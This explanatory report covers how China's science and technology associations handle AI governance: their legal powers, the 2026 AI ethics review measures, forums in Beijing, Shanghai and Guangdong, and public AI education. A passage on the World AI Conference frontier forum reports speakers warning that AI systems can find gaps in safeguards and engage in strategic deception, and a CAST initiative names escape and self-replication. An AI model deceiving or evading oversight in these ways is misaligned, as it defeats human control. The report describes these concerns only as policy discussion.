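# China's provincial and municipal associations for science and technology and their work on AI governance

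## What are the local associations, and what authority do they have over AI?

The associations for science and technology are China's Party-led membership bodies for scientists and engineers. Each province has one, as do cities and counties, with the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) above them at the national level. They hold academic meetings, teach the public about science, report scientists' opinions to officials and supervise learned societies, which each represent a single discipline such as computing or automation. All of this work now involves AI, but local associations have no power to regulate it, so they cannot license a model, fine a company or halt a laboratory's project. Their formal authority covers their own member societies and, more loosely, their branches. Beyond these, they rely on persuasion and on tasks government departments assign them.

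### CAST and the local level

CAST was formed in September 1958, when the All-China Federation of Natural Science Societies merged with the All-China Association for Science Popularization. It is a people's organization, the Chinese legal and political category for Party-led bodies that represent a social group, such as the national trade union and women's federations. Its charter, 中国科协 (CAST's short name in Chinese)'s *中国科学技术协会章程* (2021), describes it as a "bridge and link" between the Party and government on one side and scientific workers on the other. A Party group inside CAST leads the organization. A national congress meets every five years and elects a national committee, which elects the chairman. Wang Guangqian, a vice-chairman of China's top political advisory body, has been chairman since July 2026, according to China Daily's *Wang Guangqian elected chairman of CAST National Committee*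 (2026).

The same congress amended the charter on 10 July. In *中国科协第十一次全国代表大会闭幕*, a report on the closing session, 高 (2026) describes the amendments only in general terms, as reflecting Party doctrine and CAST's recent reforms, and mentions no change at the local level. The 2021 text is therefore still a reasonable guide to how the local level works.

There are 32 provincial-level associations, one for each of the 31 mainland provinces, autonomous regions and province-level cities, and one for the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state body that runs its own towns and farms. City and county associations come below them. Under the charter, the Party committee of the same province, city or county "leads" each association, and the association one level up "guides" it. The local association reports regularly to both, carries out CAST's resolutions and sends delegates to the congress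 of the association above. In practice, the Shanghai association therefore answers first to the city's Party committee. CAST can set a common line on AI, but a city that wants to build an AI industry will probably want its association to help.

Under the charter, a local congress elects a committee every five years, and the committee elects the local association's chair and vice-chairs. The association files the result with the association above it, which has no stated right to reject it. But the charter also provides for a Party group in each local association, and under the Party's constitution, the Party organization that approves such a group decides who sits on it. The local Party committee therefore directly influences the association's leadership despite these elections. The charter lists government appropriations first among the associations' sources of funding, ahead of sponsorship,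 donations, membership dues and income from affiliated enterprises and institutions.

In July 2026 Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, restated the arrangement in a speech to CAST's congress. He told associations at every level to put political guidance of scientists first, to mobilize them behind the five-year plan that runs to 2030, and to extend their organization into emerging fields. According to 新华社's *中国科协第十一次全国代表大会举行第二次全体会议* (2026), a dispatch from the state news agency, Cai also called on local Party committees and governments to lead the associations more strongly and support them more. AI companies and laboratories are an obvious place for the associations to expand, though the dispatch does not mention AI.

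Learned societies belong to the association at their own administrative level. A provincial computing society, for instance, accepts the leadership of the provincial association and professional guidance from the national computing society. The Shanghai association's implementing rules set out what this leadership involves (上海市科学技术协会, 2018). A member society must carry out the association's resolutions and set up a Party body, and it needs the association's consent to leave. If a society becomes inactive or disorganized, the association can order it to make corrections and then issue a warning. It can expel a society for serious breaches of the law or the charter. The association is also the supervising authority for the science-related foundations and private non-profit organizations that the city places under it. The rules give the association no powers like these over AI products or research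 projects.

Branches inside companies and universities are more loosely tied to the local associations. Under 中国科协's *企业科学技术协会组织通则*, the national rules for company branches, the company's own Party organization leads the branch, while CAST and the local association guide it. 中国科协's *高等学校科学技术协会组织通则（试行）* divides authority the same way on campuses, with the university's Party committee in the lead. For example, under the branch charter of the Communication University of China in Beijing (中国传媒大学, 2023), the branch is a grassroots organization of the Beijing association and accepts its professional guidance, but is under the leadership of the university's Party committee. When an AI company opens a branch, the local association therefore gains a channel to the company's engineers but no say over what they build. Its sanctions against a branch concern membership. Under the Shanghai rules, the city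 or district association can order a branch that has long been inactive, or has seriously broken the charter, to correct itself, and can revoke its membership if it fails to do so.

### The association and the science and technology commission

The Shanghai association is easily confused with the Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality, which is a department of the city government. Their names differ by a word or two in both Chinese and English, and officials of both bodies often appear at the same AI events. Beijing has a commission of the same kind, and Guangdong's equivalent is a provincial department.

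| | Shanghai association | Shanghai science and technology commission |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | People's organization under the city's Party committee | Department of the city government |
| Funding | Special funds for academic exchange, popularization, talent and awards | Public money for the city's research programs |
| Licensing | Admits member societies and approves branches; licenses no AI product | Administers science programs; does not register public chatbots |
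| Penalties | Correction orders and loss of membership, for member societies and branches; formal warnings for societies | Can end a publicly funded project, recover the money and bar offenders from further funding |

The commission's penalties for research that violates ethical norms come from the national Law on Progress of Science and Technology. The commission is only one of several departments involved in governing AI. A company that offers a generative AI service to the public, for example, deals with the national internet regulator (the Cyberspace Administration of China) and its provincial offices.

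Government departments can narrow the gap by handing work to the associations and learned societies. CAST's charter allows learned societies to take on evaluating research, certifying engineers' qualifications, drafting technical standards and nominating candidates for state prizes. It also commits CAST to support local associations that take over public science services. The Shanghai association's rules have a similar clause for its own societies. A society that writes a standard for AI products could therefore affect companies, but only through the power of a regulator or large buyer that adopts the standard.

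### What the national rules give the associations to do

Science ethics is a fairly recent addition to the associations' duties. The Shanghai association's 2018 rules cover research integrity and scientific morality but don't separately mention the ethics of technology, as CAST's 2021 charter does. In 2022 the central Party and government offices issued the *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics*. *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs, treats the opinions as the top-level design for everything that followed. The opinions give learned societies a supporting role in involving their members in ethics governance, encouraging self-discipline and explaining ethics to the public. They also include a plan for a national society for science and technology ethics, which took more than four years to carry out.

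The associations' strongest legal basis is the science popularization law, which the National People's Congress Standing Committee passed in 2002 and revised in December 2024. Science popularization is the Chinese policy term for teaching the public about science. The law names associations for science and technology at every level as the main social force in this work. They organize activities for the public, help governments draw up popularization plans and advise on them. The government's science departments remain responsible for planning and inspection. The law covers AI like any other branch of science, so a local association needs no special permission to run a course on chatbots or deepfakes.

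The rules on AI ethics are more demanding, and the associations have a smaller role in them. These rules build on China's general measures for the ethics review of science and technology, in which a committee examines a project for ethical risks and approves it, sends it back or refuses it. China made the general measures public in October 2023, and CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, offers them in English as *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft of separate measures for AI. CSET's translation of that draft, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), lists eleven issuing bodies, with CAST last.

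The ministry and nine other bodies issued the final measures, still a trial version, on 20 March 2026. They took effect the same day and were released to the public at the start of April. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) dates the ministry's announcement to 3 April. Compared with the list of issuers in SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, the culture ministry and the financial regulator had dropped out and the education ministry had joined. CAST was again a signatory.

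Under the final text, universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies whose AI research or development carries ethical risks must set up their own ethics committees to conduct the first review. The committees must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law, and at least five members must attend a full review meeting. The committees examine, among other things, how developers chose the training data, whether users can intervene in the system and whether its logs make errors traceable. They normally decide within 30 days. An organization without a capable committee can ask an outside service center to conduct the review.

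Three kinds of project need a second review by a panel of experts:

- systems that merge human and machine and strongly affect people's behavior, emotions or health
- models and applications able to mobilize public opinion or steer social consciousness
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or health

Central government bodies organize the second review for the institutions and state enterprises directly under them. For everyone else, "the locality" organizes it, which the measures define as the provincial department that the provincial government has put in charge of AI ethics review. Provinces can also use existing institutions to set up service centers. Projects already subject to registration or approval under the rules for algorithms and generative AI can skip the second review if that process covers ethics. SESEC points out that the measures set no penalties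 of their own, and that violations are punished under existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific research.

The final measures do not name local associations. Several articles mention "science and technology social organizations", a phrase that fits learned societies better than the associations above them. These organizations may help write standards, study review methods, train specialists, educate the public and draft detailed review guidelines for their own fields, but they are not required to. The text does not prevent a province from basing a service center at its association or at one of the association's societies, which would bring the association much closer to actual review. But the provincial department would make that choice and supervise the center.

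The first attempt to put the measures into practice also went through the government channel. In May 2026 the industry ministry opened a pilot program for ethics review and services. According to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026), the program begins in provincial-level regions that have national pilot zones for AI innovation and application. Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong have such zones.

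### The national line in 2026

CAST has more room to act through its societies than through regulation. On 13 April 2026, ten days after the ministry announced the ethics measures, 16 national societies under CAST, including the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, published an initiative on global AI governance. The societies drafted it "under the organization of" CAST, according to the introduction to 中国科协's *全球人工智能治理科技社团倡议* (2026), so it is best read as a CAST document signed by the 16 societies.

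In its sections on safety, the societies say that AI should remain under human control and that ethics review should continue throughout research. They list present harms such as disinformation, privacy leaks and the manipulation of models, alongside the possibility that AI systems might escape control, replicate themselves or break out of their environment. They propose joint research on how to assess such risks and give early warning of them. They also support a governance body for AI within the United Nations framework and more help for developing countries, and they oppose "technological hegemony" and exclusive "small circles". The final section, which is the closest to a local association's daily work, covers popularization and public dialogue that give people an accurate idea of what AI can do and what its risks are.

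The immediate background to that international language was a dispute over a leading AI conference. Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance* (2026) reports that CAST and several societies announced a boycott of the conference in late March, after its organizers cited a US sanctions list to bar some Chinese scholars from submitting papers. The initiative is not binding and sets no deadlines, but it gives the rest of the CAST system approved language to use. CAST's society for youth science educators reposted the text on the day it appeared and urged science teachers to act on it.

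The national ethics society foreseen in 2022 was founded on 27 November 2026 at Fudan University in Shanghai. According to 温 and 樊's *推动科技向上向善 中国科技伦理学会成立* (2026), the China Society for Science and Technology Ethics is a voluntary, non-profit academic body supervised by CAST, with its secretariat at Fudan. Its first president is Mei Hong, a Peking University professor and member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The society plans to conduct research across disciplines, draft ethical norms and guidelines, promote standards, advise policymakers, train specialists and educate the public. The Shanghai association has no formal role in the society, even though the secretariat is in its city. The society held an AI ethics forum at Fudan in November 2025, while it was still in preparation. The university's president thanked the Shanghai association for its guidance and support, but Fudan University's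 *Ethics in the AI Era* (2025) does not list the association among the forum's organizers or co-hosts.

Jiang Xiaojuan, a governance scholar who helped unveil the society's plaque, told its founding conference that science ethics has plenty of consensus but too little action, because its principles come without concrete measures that anyone could apply (刘 2026, *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理*). The AI ethics measures allow organizations like the new society to write detailed review guidelines for their fields, and thousands of company and university committees will need such guidelines. If they adopt the society's, CAST will have influenced AI review in every province without any local association gaining new powers.

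## What do the associations do about AI ethics and governance?

The associations mostly hold meetings. In 2026 the Beijing and Shanghai associations held a forum, a lecture and a legal salon about AI, usually with a partner such as a university. The main subjects were research integrity and intellectual property. News accounts of these events mention no resulting guideline, pledge or formal proposal.

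Chinese news reports usually distinguish the bodies that host an event and are responsible for it (主办) from those that organize it on the day (承办) and those that assist (协办). An association that shares the hosting is a co-host. The reports also tend to list the officials who attended, which makes it easy to credit an association with an event that someone else held. If an association only sent an official, it was a guest, and its presence is weak evidence that it was involved in the program.

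### Beijing

Since 2003, a yearly forum in Beijing has brought natural scientists together with scholars from the humanities and social sciences. The Beijing association and the Beijing Federation of Social Science Circles co-hosted the 24th forum on 10 November 2026 at Zhongguancun Laboratory, which assisted. The theme was research in an age of data and AI. According to Beijing Daily's *北京自然科学界和社会科学界联席会议论坛举办* (2026), some talks covered how data and AI change the way researchers produce knowledge, theories and methods, and others covered basic research. A third topic was the challenges these technologies pose for research ethics and how to govern the risks.

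The discussion was about the ethics of using AI in research, which is a narrower subject than the ethics of AI. It includes problems such as a scientist citing a paper that a chatbot made up, but not a company's decision about whether its chatbot is safe to release. Beijing Daily names no speakers and calls the risks serious without listing them. It presents the forum as a place where the two camps work together on questions of strategic importance to the capital, so some of the discussion may reach city officials, but it reports no recommendation to them. The forum shows little more than that the association thinks the subject deserves a session.

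A month earlier, on 14 October, three academics spoke at the Communication University of China in a lecture series that belongs to the association. The series covers scientific morality and the "spirit of scientists", an official phrase for the virtues the Party expects of researchers. The speakers, as listed in 千龙网's *“AI领航·经世致用——人工智能时代科学家精神”宣讲报告会在中传举办* (2026), were:

- Liu Yun, a professor of public policy at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences
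- Zhao Yong, who heads the information research center at China Agricultural University
- Hong Zhisheng, a researcher at a science policy institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences

They talked to students and staff about research integrity, innovation and the scientific spirit. They said that tools and methods change but honesty, rigor and responsibility remain the basis of research. The university has a branch of the Beijing association, which may have arranged the visit, though 千龙网 does not name an organizer. Its account is general and mentions no rule on, for example, when a student should declare a chatbot's help with a thesis.

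### The Shanghai salon

The clearest example of an association's own work on AI governance is a salon held at the Shanghai Science Hall on 3 June 2026. The Shanghai association co-hosted it with the East China University of Political Science and Law, and the association's legal advisory committee was one of the two organizers. According to 江 (2026), *这场主题沙龙上，他们热议AI治理与科技工作者权益保障*, the salon was meant to address the rights of scientific workers, including new kinds of rights, as AI transforms their work.

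The salon was part of the program for National Science and Technology Workers' Day, which falls on 30 May. This helps explain why the association approached AI governance through AI's possible effects on scientists' work, reputations and legal position.

Ding Kuiling, the president of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, opened the event by video. He said that AI tests researchers' originality, critical spirit and ethical commitment, and he asked them to keep thinking independently and to stay within the law. Han Zhiqiang, the association's Party secretary and a vice-chair, said that AI is reshaping innovation but also brings risks. He promised that the association would bring the courts' experience into research and development and help legal services reach frontier industries.

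In the first of the four main talks, Wang Yanfeng, executive dean of Jiao Tong's School of Artificial Intelligence, described the university's fund for protecting researchers' rights in their original work, a "30-30 plan" meant to keep research compliant, and an industrial research institute that turns results into products. Wang presented these as parts of one cycle, in which the school recruits talent, makes discoveries, commercializes them and feeds the proceeds back into the discipline. 江 does not explain what the compliance plan requires.

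Ling Song, who presides over a division of the Shanghai Intellectual Property Court, spoke about digital avatars and "personality distillation". A digital avatar is an AI replica of a person's appearance or voice. Personality distillation uses records of what a person has said and written to build a model that imitates how they talk or think. If a company sold a convincing copy of a well-known professor's lectures and manner, it would not be obvious which existing right the copy infringed. Ling used typical cases to show how the court reasons, and said it would remain cautious while clarifying the limits of each party's responsibility and continuing to refine its rules.

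This was probably the most useful talk for companies in the audience, because a firm that knows how the local court thinks about avatars can change its contracts or ask for consent before anyone sues. The association provided the venue and the audience, but the talk's authority came from the court.

Wang Qian, a professor at the co-hosting law university, discussed liability for what AI systems generate. A user might ask an image service for a picture and get one that copies a protected work. The company offering the service may be using a model developed by a third party, which didn't know about the request or the picture. Wang asked whether that developer should be liable for the infringement. He started from the principle that responsibility should match power, which suggests that developers should be liable for what they can control, and he proposed judging infringement by how people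 actually use the system. 江 calls the approach workable but doesn't say how it would affect developers.

The speaker from industry was Liao Hu, who runs a digital-human project at the AI company SenseTime. Liao presented the company's products and its latest work on "trusted" digital humans. He also described the drafting of China's first national standard for virtual humans, which sets technical requirements for those used in customer service. Its number, GB/T 46483-2025, marks it as a recommended standard, so it binds a company only if a law, a regulator or a contract refers to it.

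Guests from universities and companies then discussed AI governance, the protection of rights and compliance. 江 reports no guideline, pledge or proposal at the end. The salon did bring together a judge, a copyright scholar, an AI company and the association's lawyers to discuss questions that the courts have not fully settled. Those contacts may matter later, for instance if the legal committee advises a member on an avatar dispute, but the effect would be hard to trace.

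### The World AI Conference

Shanghai's best-known AI event is the World AI Conference, which ran from 17 to 20 July 2026 together with a high-level meeting on global AI governance. Nine national ministries and commissions hosted it jointly with the Shanghai government, according to People's Daily Online's *中国与世界共创“年轻的事业”* (2026). The Shanghai association is not among these main hosts, so any part it plays must be in the individual forums.

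Other bodies ran three of the conference forums closest to the association's interests. The conference's organizing committee hosted the science frontier forum on 17 July, which gave much of its time to AI safety. The Shanghai AI Laboratory organized it, with guidance from the science ministry. *中外学者共议AI能力边界与安全底线* (龙 and 王, 2026) lists no association in any role. On the same day Fudan University and the Global AI Innovation Governance Center, whose director is Fudan's president, hosted a forum on global governance and sustainable development, with help from Alibaba's cloud business. *AI未来发展论坛* (江, 2026) reports that Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the government of Xuhui District organized a forum on links between universities and industry on 18 July. The local officials who gave addresses at the two university forums came from the city and district governments. The association may still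 have contributed to some other part of the conference.

江 (2026), in *“人工智能全球治理与可持续发展：挑战与应对”论坛举办*, reports that at the Fudan forum the center released a 2026 index of global AI governance and version 2.0 of Yijian, a system of AI agents for ethics review. Many of the ethics committees that the national measures require will be new to the task. If Yijian helps them, it would affect governance more directly than another discussion would, but 江 gives no test results for it.

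CAST can work directly with its own partners in Shanghai on an ethics event, without the Shanghai association, as it did for the AI ethics forum at Fudan University in November 2025. Fudan lists three co-hosts: its own School of Philosophy, an ethics institute it shares with CAST, and CAST's National Academy of Innovation Strategy.

### Guangdong

Feng Juan, a mid-ranking official of the Guangdong association, was a guest at a forum on AI in academic research at South China University of Technology in Guangzhou on 20 September 2026. More than 200 people attended. The hosts were the university, the newspaper China Science Daily, the publisher Science Press and a Guangdong institute for academic exchange. *第十七届创新发展论坛聚焦学术与科研场景下的AI* (朱, 2026) lists Feng among those present but reports no speech or other contribution from the association.

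The forum was more concrete than the Beijing events on the same subject. Tan Chunlin, an editor of a science journal at South China Normal University, talked about AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks such as searching literature or writing code. Tan accepted that they save time on routine work but worried about data security, false output and academic dishonesty. Tan suggested that researchers should check everything an agent produces, disclose that they used it, keep unpublished manuscripts from leaking through it, and remain responsible for the result.

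Liu Guoxing, who chairs the exchange institute, presented an integrity-checking platform that the company AiScholar launched at the forum. The platform checks a paper's authorship, text, images and references for warning signs. Liu said the company's conference software already runs these checks on more than 100,000 manuscripts a year.

AiScholar also pledged to offer university libraries, research institutes and journals free checks for suspect references, beginning with 100 institutions and 300,000 checks. The company was one of the forum's two organizers, so the event was partly a product launch, and 朱 gives no figure for how often the platform wrongly flags an honest author. Still, the forum presented a tool, a specific pledge and a set of rules that researchers could follow the next day. None of these came from the Guangdong association, so counting Feng's attendance as sponsorship would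 wrongly credit the association with all three.

The Greater Bay Area Science Forum is a much larger government event, created by the governments of Guangdong, Hong Kong and Macao and first held in December 2021. The 2026 forum ran from 31 October to 2 November, with guidance from the science ministry and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It had 15 specialist sub-forums and four Nobel laureates among its guests (马 and 钟, 2026, *聚焦大湾区｜粤港澳三地联动举办2026大湾区科学论坛*). A deputy secretary-general of the provincial government explained the forum's purpose to Science and Technology Daily (*从科学盛会到创新雨林*, 2026).

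One sub-forum, on AI, met in Nansha, a district of Guangzhou (郑, 2026, *2026大湾区科学论坛人工智能分论坛在广州南沙举办*). For the whole forum, Science and Technology Daily lists mainly research programs, funding agreements and technology transfer as results. They include a consensus document on precision medicine and, for AI, a call to set up a provincial alliance for its use in science. The newspaper does not connect the Guangdong association with any of these results. Scientists from the association's member societies may well have spoken at the forum, but that would not make the forum the association's work.

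### Which risks come up

Research integrity and ownership dominate the associations' own events. The more alarming risks appear in the reports of an event that other bodies ran.

| Risk | Events that an association hosted or co-hosted | Events that others held |
|---|---|---|
| Careless or dishonest research with AI | Beijing forum and lecture | Guangzhou forum on AI in research |
| Copyright and liability for AI output | Shanghai salon | None reported |
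| Imitation of real people | Shanghai salon | None reported |
| Leaks of data and manuscripts | None reported | Guangzhou forum on AI in research |
| Catastrophic misuse, such as a pandemic | None reported | Science frontier forum, World AI Conference |
| AI that deceives people or evades safeguards | None reported | Science frontier forum, World AI Conference |

Privacy comes up mainly by implication. Digital avatars raise questions about personal data and a person's control over their own face and voice, but the judge at the Shanghai salon treated them as an intellectual property issue. Jobs get less attention than one might expect from bodies that represent a profession. They come up briefly in 上海科协's *当科普创作遇上AI* (2026), an account of an October training session for science writers that a Shanghai foundation hosted and a body under the Shanghai association helped to organize. The account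 says reassuringly that AI has not come to take the writers' livelihoods, and also raises the question of whether they can believe what AI writes.

At the science frontier forum in July, by contrast, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, said by video that every country faces a common security threat from the misuse of AI. Gao Xinbo, the president of Xidian University, argued that safeguards added to a finished model no longer work, because a system that can reason, plan and use tools can find the gaps in its defenses and engage in strategic deception. Xiong Hui of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou) sorted safety work into three levels. The first uses laws and penalties to make people afraid to do harm with AI, the second uses mathematical constraints to make a system unable to do harm, and the third uses alignment with human values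 to leave the system with no wish to do harm. Xiong thinks most current work is still at the first level.

Speakers at the forum also debated whether and how to open models. Jeff Wu, an independent researcher, leaned toward open models because he found it hard to imagine a good future in which outsiders could not see how powerful systems work, though he conceded that some knowledge is dangerous once it spreads. Sören Mindermann, a researcher at Cambridge, thought the question was how to open models, not whether to. 龙 and 王 report that he wanted developers to filter the most dangerous knowledge about pandemics out of the training data, since it is hard to remove once a model has learned it. He also wanted cloud providers to check users' identities and reserve high-risk capabilities for trusted users. The accounts of the associations' events contain nothing this specific.

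A speaker in Beijing could have raised any of these dangers without it appearing in the short news reports. But if loss of control or mass-casualty misuse had been a theme of one of the events, the reports would probably have included it. Political caution is unlikely to explain the gap, because CAST's 16-society initiative openly names AI systems that escape human control. The associations' membership seems a better explanation. Most scientists and engineers use AI in their work and few build the most advanced models, so questions about citations and copyright concern more of them.

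At the founding of the national ethics society, Jiang Xiaojuan complained that principles come without concrete measures. The same is true of the associations' events. According to 刘, she proposed that markets, social bodies and citizens share the work of governance while government controls the few things that must not happen. Associations fit the first part of her proposal. So far, though, the most usable rules on AI in research have come from a journal editor at a forum where the Guangdong association was a guest.

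Chinese scientists can also discuss catastrophic risk outside the associations. Bengio started the International Dialogues on AI Safety in 2023 with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and the Chinese scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin. The group met in Beijing in 2024 and in Shanghai in 2025. The Safe AI Forum and an AI governance institute at Oxford hosted the fifth meeting in London in April 2026, where participants signed a statement asking governments to act together against AI cyberattacks and the spread of techniques for biological misuse. According to 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), they warned that attackers with limited skills and no state backing could have some state-level cyber capabilities within a year.

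## How do they teach the public about AI?

Local associations teach the public about AI mainly through general science campaigns, where it is one topic among others such as spaceflight, first aid and beekeeping. The AI content tends to be robots and gadgets for visitors to try, or contests in which people make educational videos with AI. Organizers' plans and news reports contain much less about how AI goes wrong.

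These programs use the label "AI" for three kinds of activity. Some teach people to use AI, for example to translate a letter or identify a plant from a photo. Others teach people to judge it, so that they notice an invented reference or suspect that a relative's voice on the phone is a clone. A third group only uses AI to make educational material, on subjects as varied as drowning and herbal medicine.

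### From the national plan to the neighborhood

The revised science popularization law makes September National Science Popularization Month. CAST presented the 2026 program at a press conference on 26 August, under the theme "Technology changes life, innovation wins the future". Each region was to hold a main event that drew on its own strengths. CAST itself emphasized basic research, according to the Beijing Daily report *2026年全国科普月活动9月启幕 多场特色活动打造科技探索之旅* (2026). Twenty-four national societies were to run activities on the subject, and one of the two main exhibitions at the China Science and Technology Museum was about the brain. The works chosen for display from 21,000 submissions were to include AI agents that explain science.

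Two days later the Beijing city government held its own press conference, where Meng Fanxing, a vice-chair of the Beijing association, described the local program. Meng is also deputy head of the city office that carries out the national plan for scientific literacy. This second post probably helps the association coordinate parks, museums and government departments that it doesn't control. 新京报's *北京市全国科普月活动9月启幕，六大主题活动打造科普盛宴* (2026) reports that more than 50 university and institute laboratories, production lines and similar sites would open to the public. For neighborhoods without such sites nearby, the organizers would select more than 150 packs of teaching resources, 5,000 books and almost 100 videos. 新京报 does not mention how many of these deal with AI.

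The month and the three-day 16th Beijing Science Carnival both opened on 4 September in Huairou Science City, a cluster of laboratories on Beijing's northern outskirts. The Beijing association and the Huairou district government were the hosts, according to 人民日报海外版, the overseas edition of People's Daily. More than 100 exhibitors took part. A robot band played the folk song "Jasmine Flower" with human musicians, and visitors could run a clock on pieces of zinc and copper or look at the sun through a special telescope, according to 北京日报.

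AI had a small place in the carnival's plan. It shared one of the six exhibition zones with energy, biomedicine and the breeding of seeds in space, according to 新京报. The other zones covered basic research, farming, cooperation with Tianjin and Hebei, public safety and health, and science shows. The association's six themed programs for the rest of the month covered science education for young people, universities, the 70th anniversary of China's space program, emergencies, parks and reading. None was about AI, though some exhibitors and open laboratories probably showed it anyway.

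The districts had their own main events, and Haidian, which has many of Beijing's universities and AI companies, built its event around AI. The Haidian district association and a subdistrict office hosted it from 4 to 6 September in a food market below the offices of the video app Douyin. Admission was free. 北京日报's *北京海淀“嗨AI·科技新生代”科学嘉年华连开3天* (2026) describes a virtual AI host, humanoid robots, translation devices, a brain-computer interface and a machine that uses AI to change a visitor's outfit on screen. Exhibitors included iFlytek and Lenovo. Two researchers talked about their careers and encouraged the young people in the audience. The report mentions no session on AI's errors, privacy or fraud, although there were other talks over the weekend.

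Even in Haidian, the activities covered bumblebees, paper-cutting and fencing as well as AI. In Daxing, another district, visitors poured water into a rain gauge to see how it works and queued for a virtual-reality ride, 北京日报 reports. How much AI residents saw therefore depended a good deal on the district.

Other bodies also ran events under the month's name. The Beijing Academy of Science and Technology, a research institution, held an event at the Beijing Planetarium on 12 and 13 September with AI as one of several themes (中国科学报 lists the academy as the host). An "AI social science interaction zone" in Ditan Park belonged to a separate social science week, according to 北京日报's *六大专场活动推动科普与文旅等深度融合 9月北京全域将打造科普盛宴* (2026).

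### Guangdong's two contests

Guangdong's science department, education department and provincial association jointly hosted the province's 2026 science presentation contest, following a call from the newspaper Science and Technology Daily for a national contest. The hosts' notice put each city's science bureau in charge of organising local heats, in consultation with the education bureau and the city association. The local associations were thus partners in a campaign that the government's science departments led. Cities that held heats could send six adults and three school pupils to the finals in Guangzhou from 11 to 13 September.

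Contestants chose their own topics. A contestant could explain why chatbots make things up, for example, but nothing in the rules encouraged anyone to pick AI. Contestants had three minutes in the semifinal and five in the final, where judges also asked questions. Content was worth 60 of the 100 points, delivery 30, and appearance and manner 10. The body that nominated a contestant had to certify that the talk contained no political or scientific errors.

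The second contest is the province's "AI plus science popularization" contest, now in its second edition. It had one track for universities and another for people who work in popularization. The organizers planned ten themed rounds between April and August 2026, with online training in the evenings. Entrants needed no experience with AI. They could submit videos, comics or illustrated articles, and AI had to generate more than half of each work. The themes included health, telephone and online fraud, mental health, low-carbon living and AIDS prevention. None of the themes was AI itself, though an entry on fraud could have dealt with cloned voices or faked video.

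The plan rewards popularity heavily. Points make up 60% of the final result, and a quality review makes up the other 40%. An entrant earns one point for attending a training session and submitting a work, and one for every 100 views the work gets on social media. A video with 10,000 views therefore earns 100 points, which the entrant can also exchange for 50 hours of volunteer service. Scientific depth and reliable sources account for 30 of the 100 marks in the quality review, or about an eighth of the final result. The organizers give feedback on drafts and check for bought views, but a contest about AI-generated science content needs to put accuracy first, because AI can produce a convincing and attractive video that is wrong.

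The Guangdong Science Popularization Volunteers Association and a charitable foundation hosted this contest. The provincial association for science and technology was the "guiding unit", a role that lends a project official backing, and city associations and university branches assisted. The plan does not state whether the provincial association also legally supervises the volunteer body. The volunteer body designed the contest around its own needs, using it also to test a standard for rating volunteers and to fill its list of trained ones. It therefore deserves most of the credit, and the provincial association deserves some for its backing and its network.

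It can also be hard to tell from an event's theme what people will learn. In May 2025 the Guangzhou association co-hosted the city's yearly science week with two other bodies and the city's science bureau, which coordinated it. Baiyun District chose the theme "AI empowerment, a digital and intelligent future". 广州市政府's *2025年广州科技活动周工作方案* (2025) lists the district's activities as an opening ceremony, a night-time search for fireflies and the selection of outstanding scientific workers.

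### Training for writers and older people

There is less evidence from Shanghai. The main example is the October training session for science writers, which was mostly about making educational material with AI. It could reach the public through the writers' later work, but it was not a course for pupils, older people or officials. The city's science and technology commission handles much of the other public science work. It certifies science education sites and funds popularization projects.

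In Haiyan County, in neighboring Zhejiang, 121 villages and urban communities can order science classes from a menu. Ding Liping, who chairs the county association, said that people used to ask for classes on chronic illness or how to use a smartphone, but increasingly want classes on first aid, reading medical reports, and AI applications.

吴 (2026), in *公民科学素质破20% 居省区第一*, also describes a villager in his seventies who came to a science center in Kaihua County for a class on image-recognition software. He wanted to learn which mushrooms were poisonous before picking any. The center's director gave this as an example of scientific literacy entering daily life. It also illustrates that using AI and judging it are different skills. These apps can misidentify mushrooms, so the most important lesson for this man was not to eat one based on the app alone. 吴 does not report whether the class covered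 this.

Some experts in the popularization system want more teaching about AI's faults. At a national forum in Beijing on 20 September, Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI development strategy, said that some risks come from the technology itself, because a system that generates text by probability will sometimes state falsehoods, and others come from how people use it, such as deliberate fakery and excessive reliance. He argued that regulation alone cannot deal with these risks and that the public needs enough scientific literacy to cope with them. Guangming Online (光明网), which reported the forum, added that people should learn what AI can and can't do, without worshipping it or panicking about an "AI threat".

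Gong also said there was no evidence that AI can evolve by itself. This claim is hard to reconcile with AI's growing role in AI companies' own research, and a course based on it could leave people too relaxed. Still, his two groups of risks would make a reasonable outline for a public class, and they go further than most of the local programs.

| Program | Association's role | Main AI content |
|---|---|---|
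| Beijing Science Carnival, Huairou | Beijing association co-hosted | Displays of AI as one industry among several |
| Haidian district event | District association co-hosted | Trying out AI products |
| Guangdong presentation contest | Guangdong association co-hosted | None required |
| Guangdong "AI plus" contest | Guangdong association guided | Making material with AI, with training in its use |
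| Shanghai session for writers | A body under the association helped organize | Making material with AI, with some discussion of its reliability |
| Haiyan classes, Zhejiang | County association described the program | Using AI |

### What the surveys measure

Exhibitor numbers and view counts measure a program's reach, but not what people learned. CAST's national survey of scientific literacy comes closest to measuring learning. In the 15th survey, for 2025, 16.74% of people aged 18 to 69 counted as scientifically literate, according to 人民網日本語版's *科学的素養を備えた中国国民の割合、2025年には16.74％に* (2026). The share was 19.36% among urban residents, 12.02% among rural residents and 6.45% among older people.

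Beijing and Shanghai passed 30% for the first time, and every province was above 10%, according to 光明网. Zhejiang was the first province to pass 20%, not counting the province-level cities of Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin, so Guangdong was between 10% and 20%.

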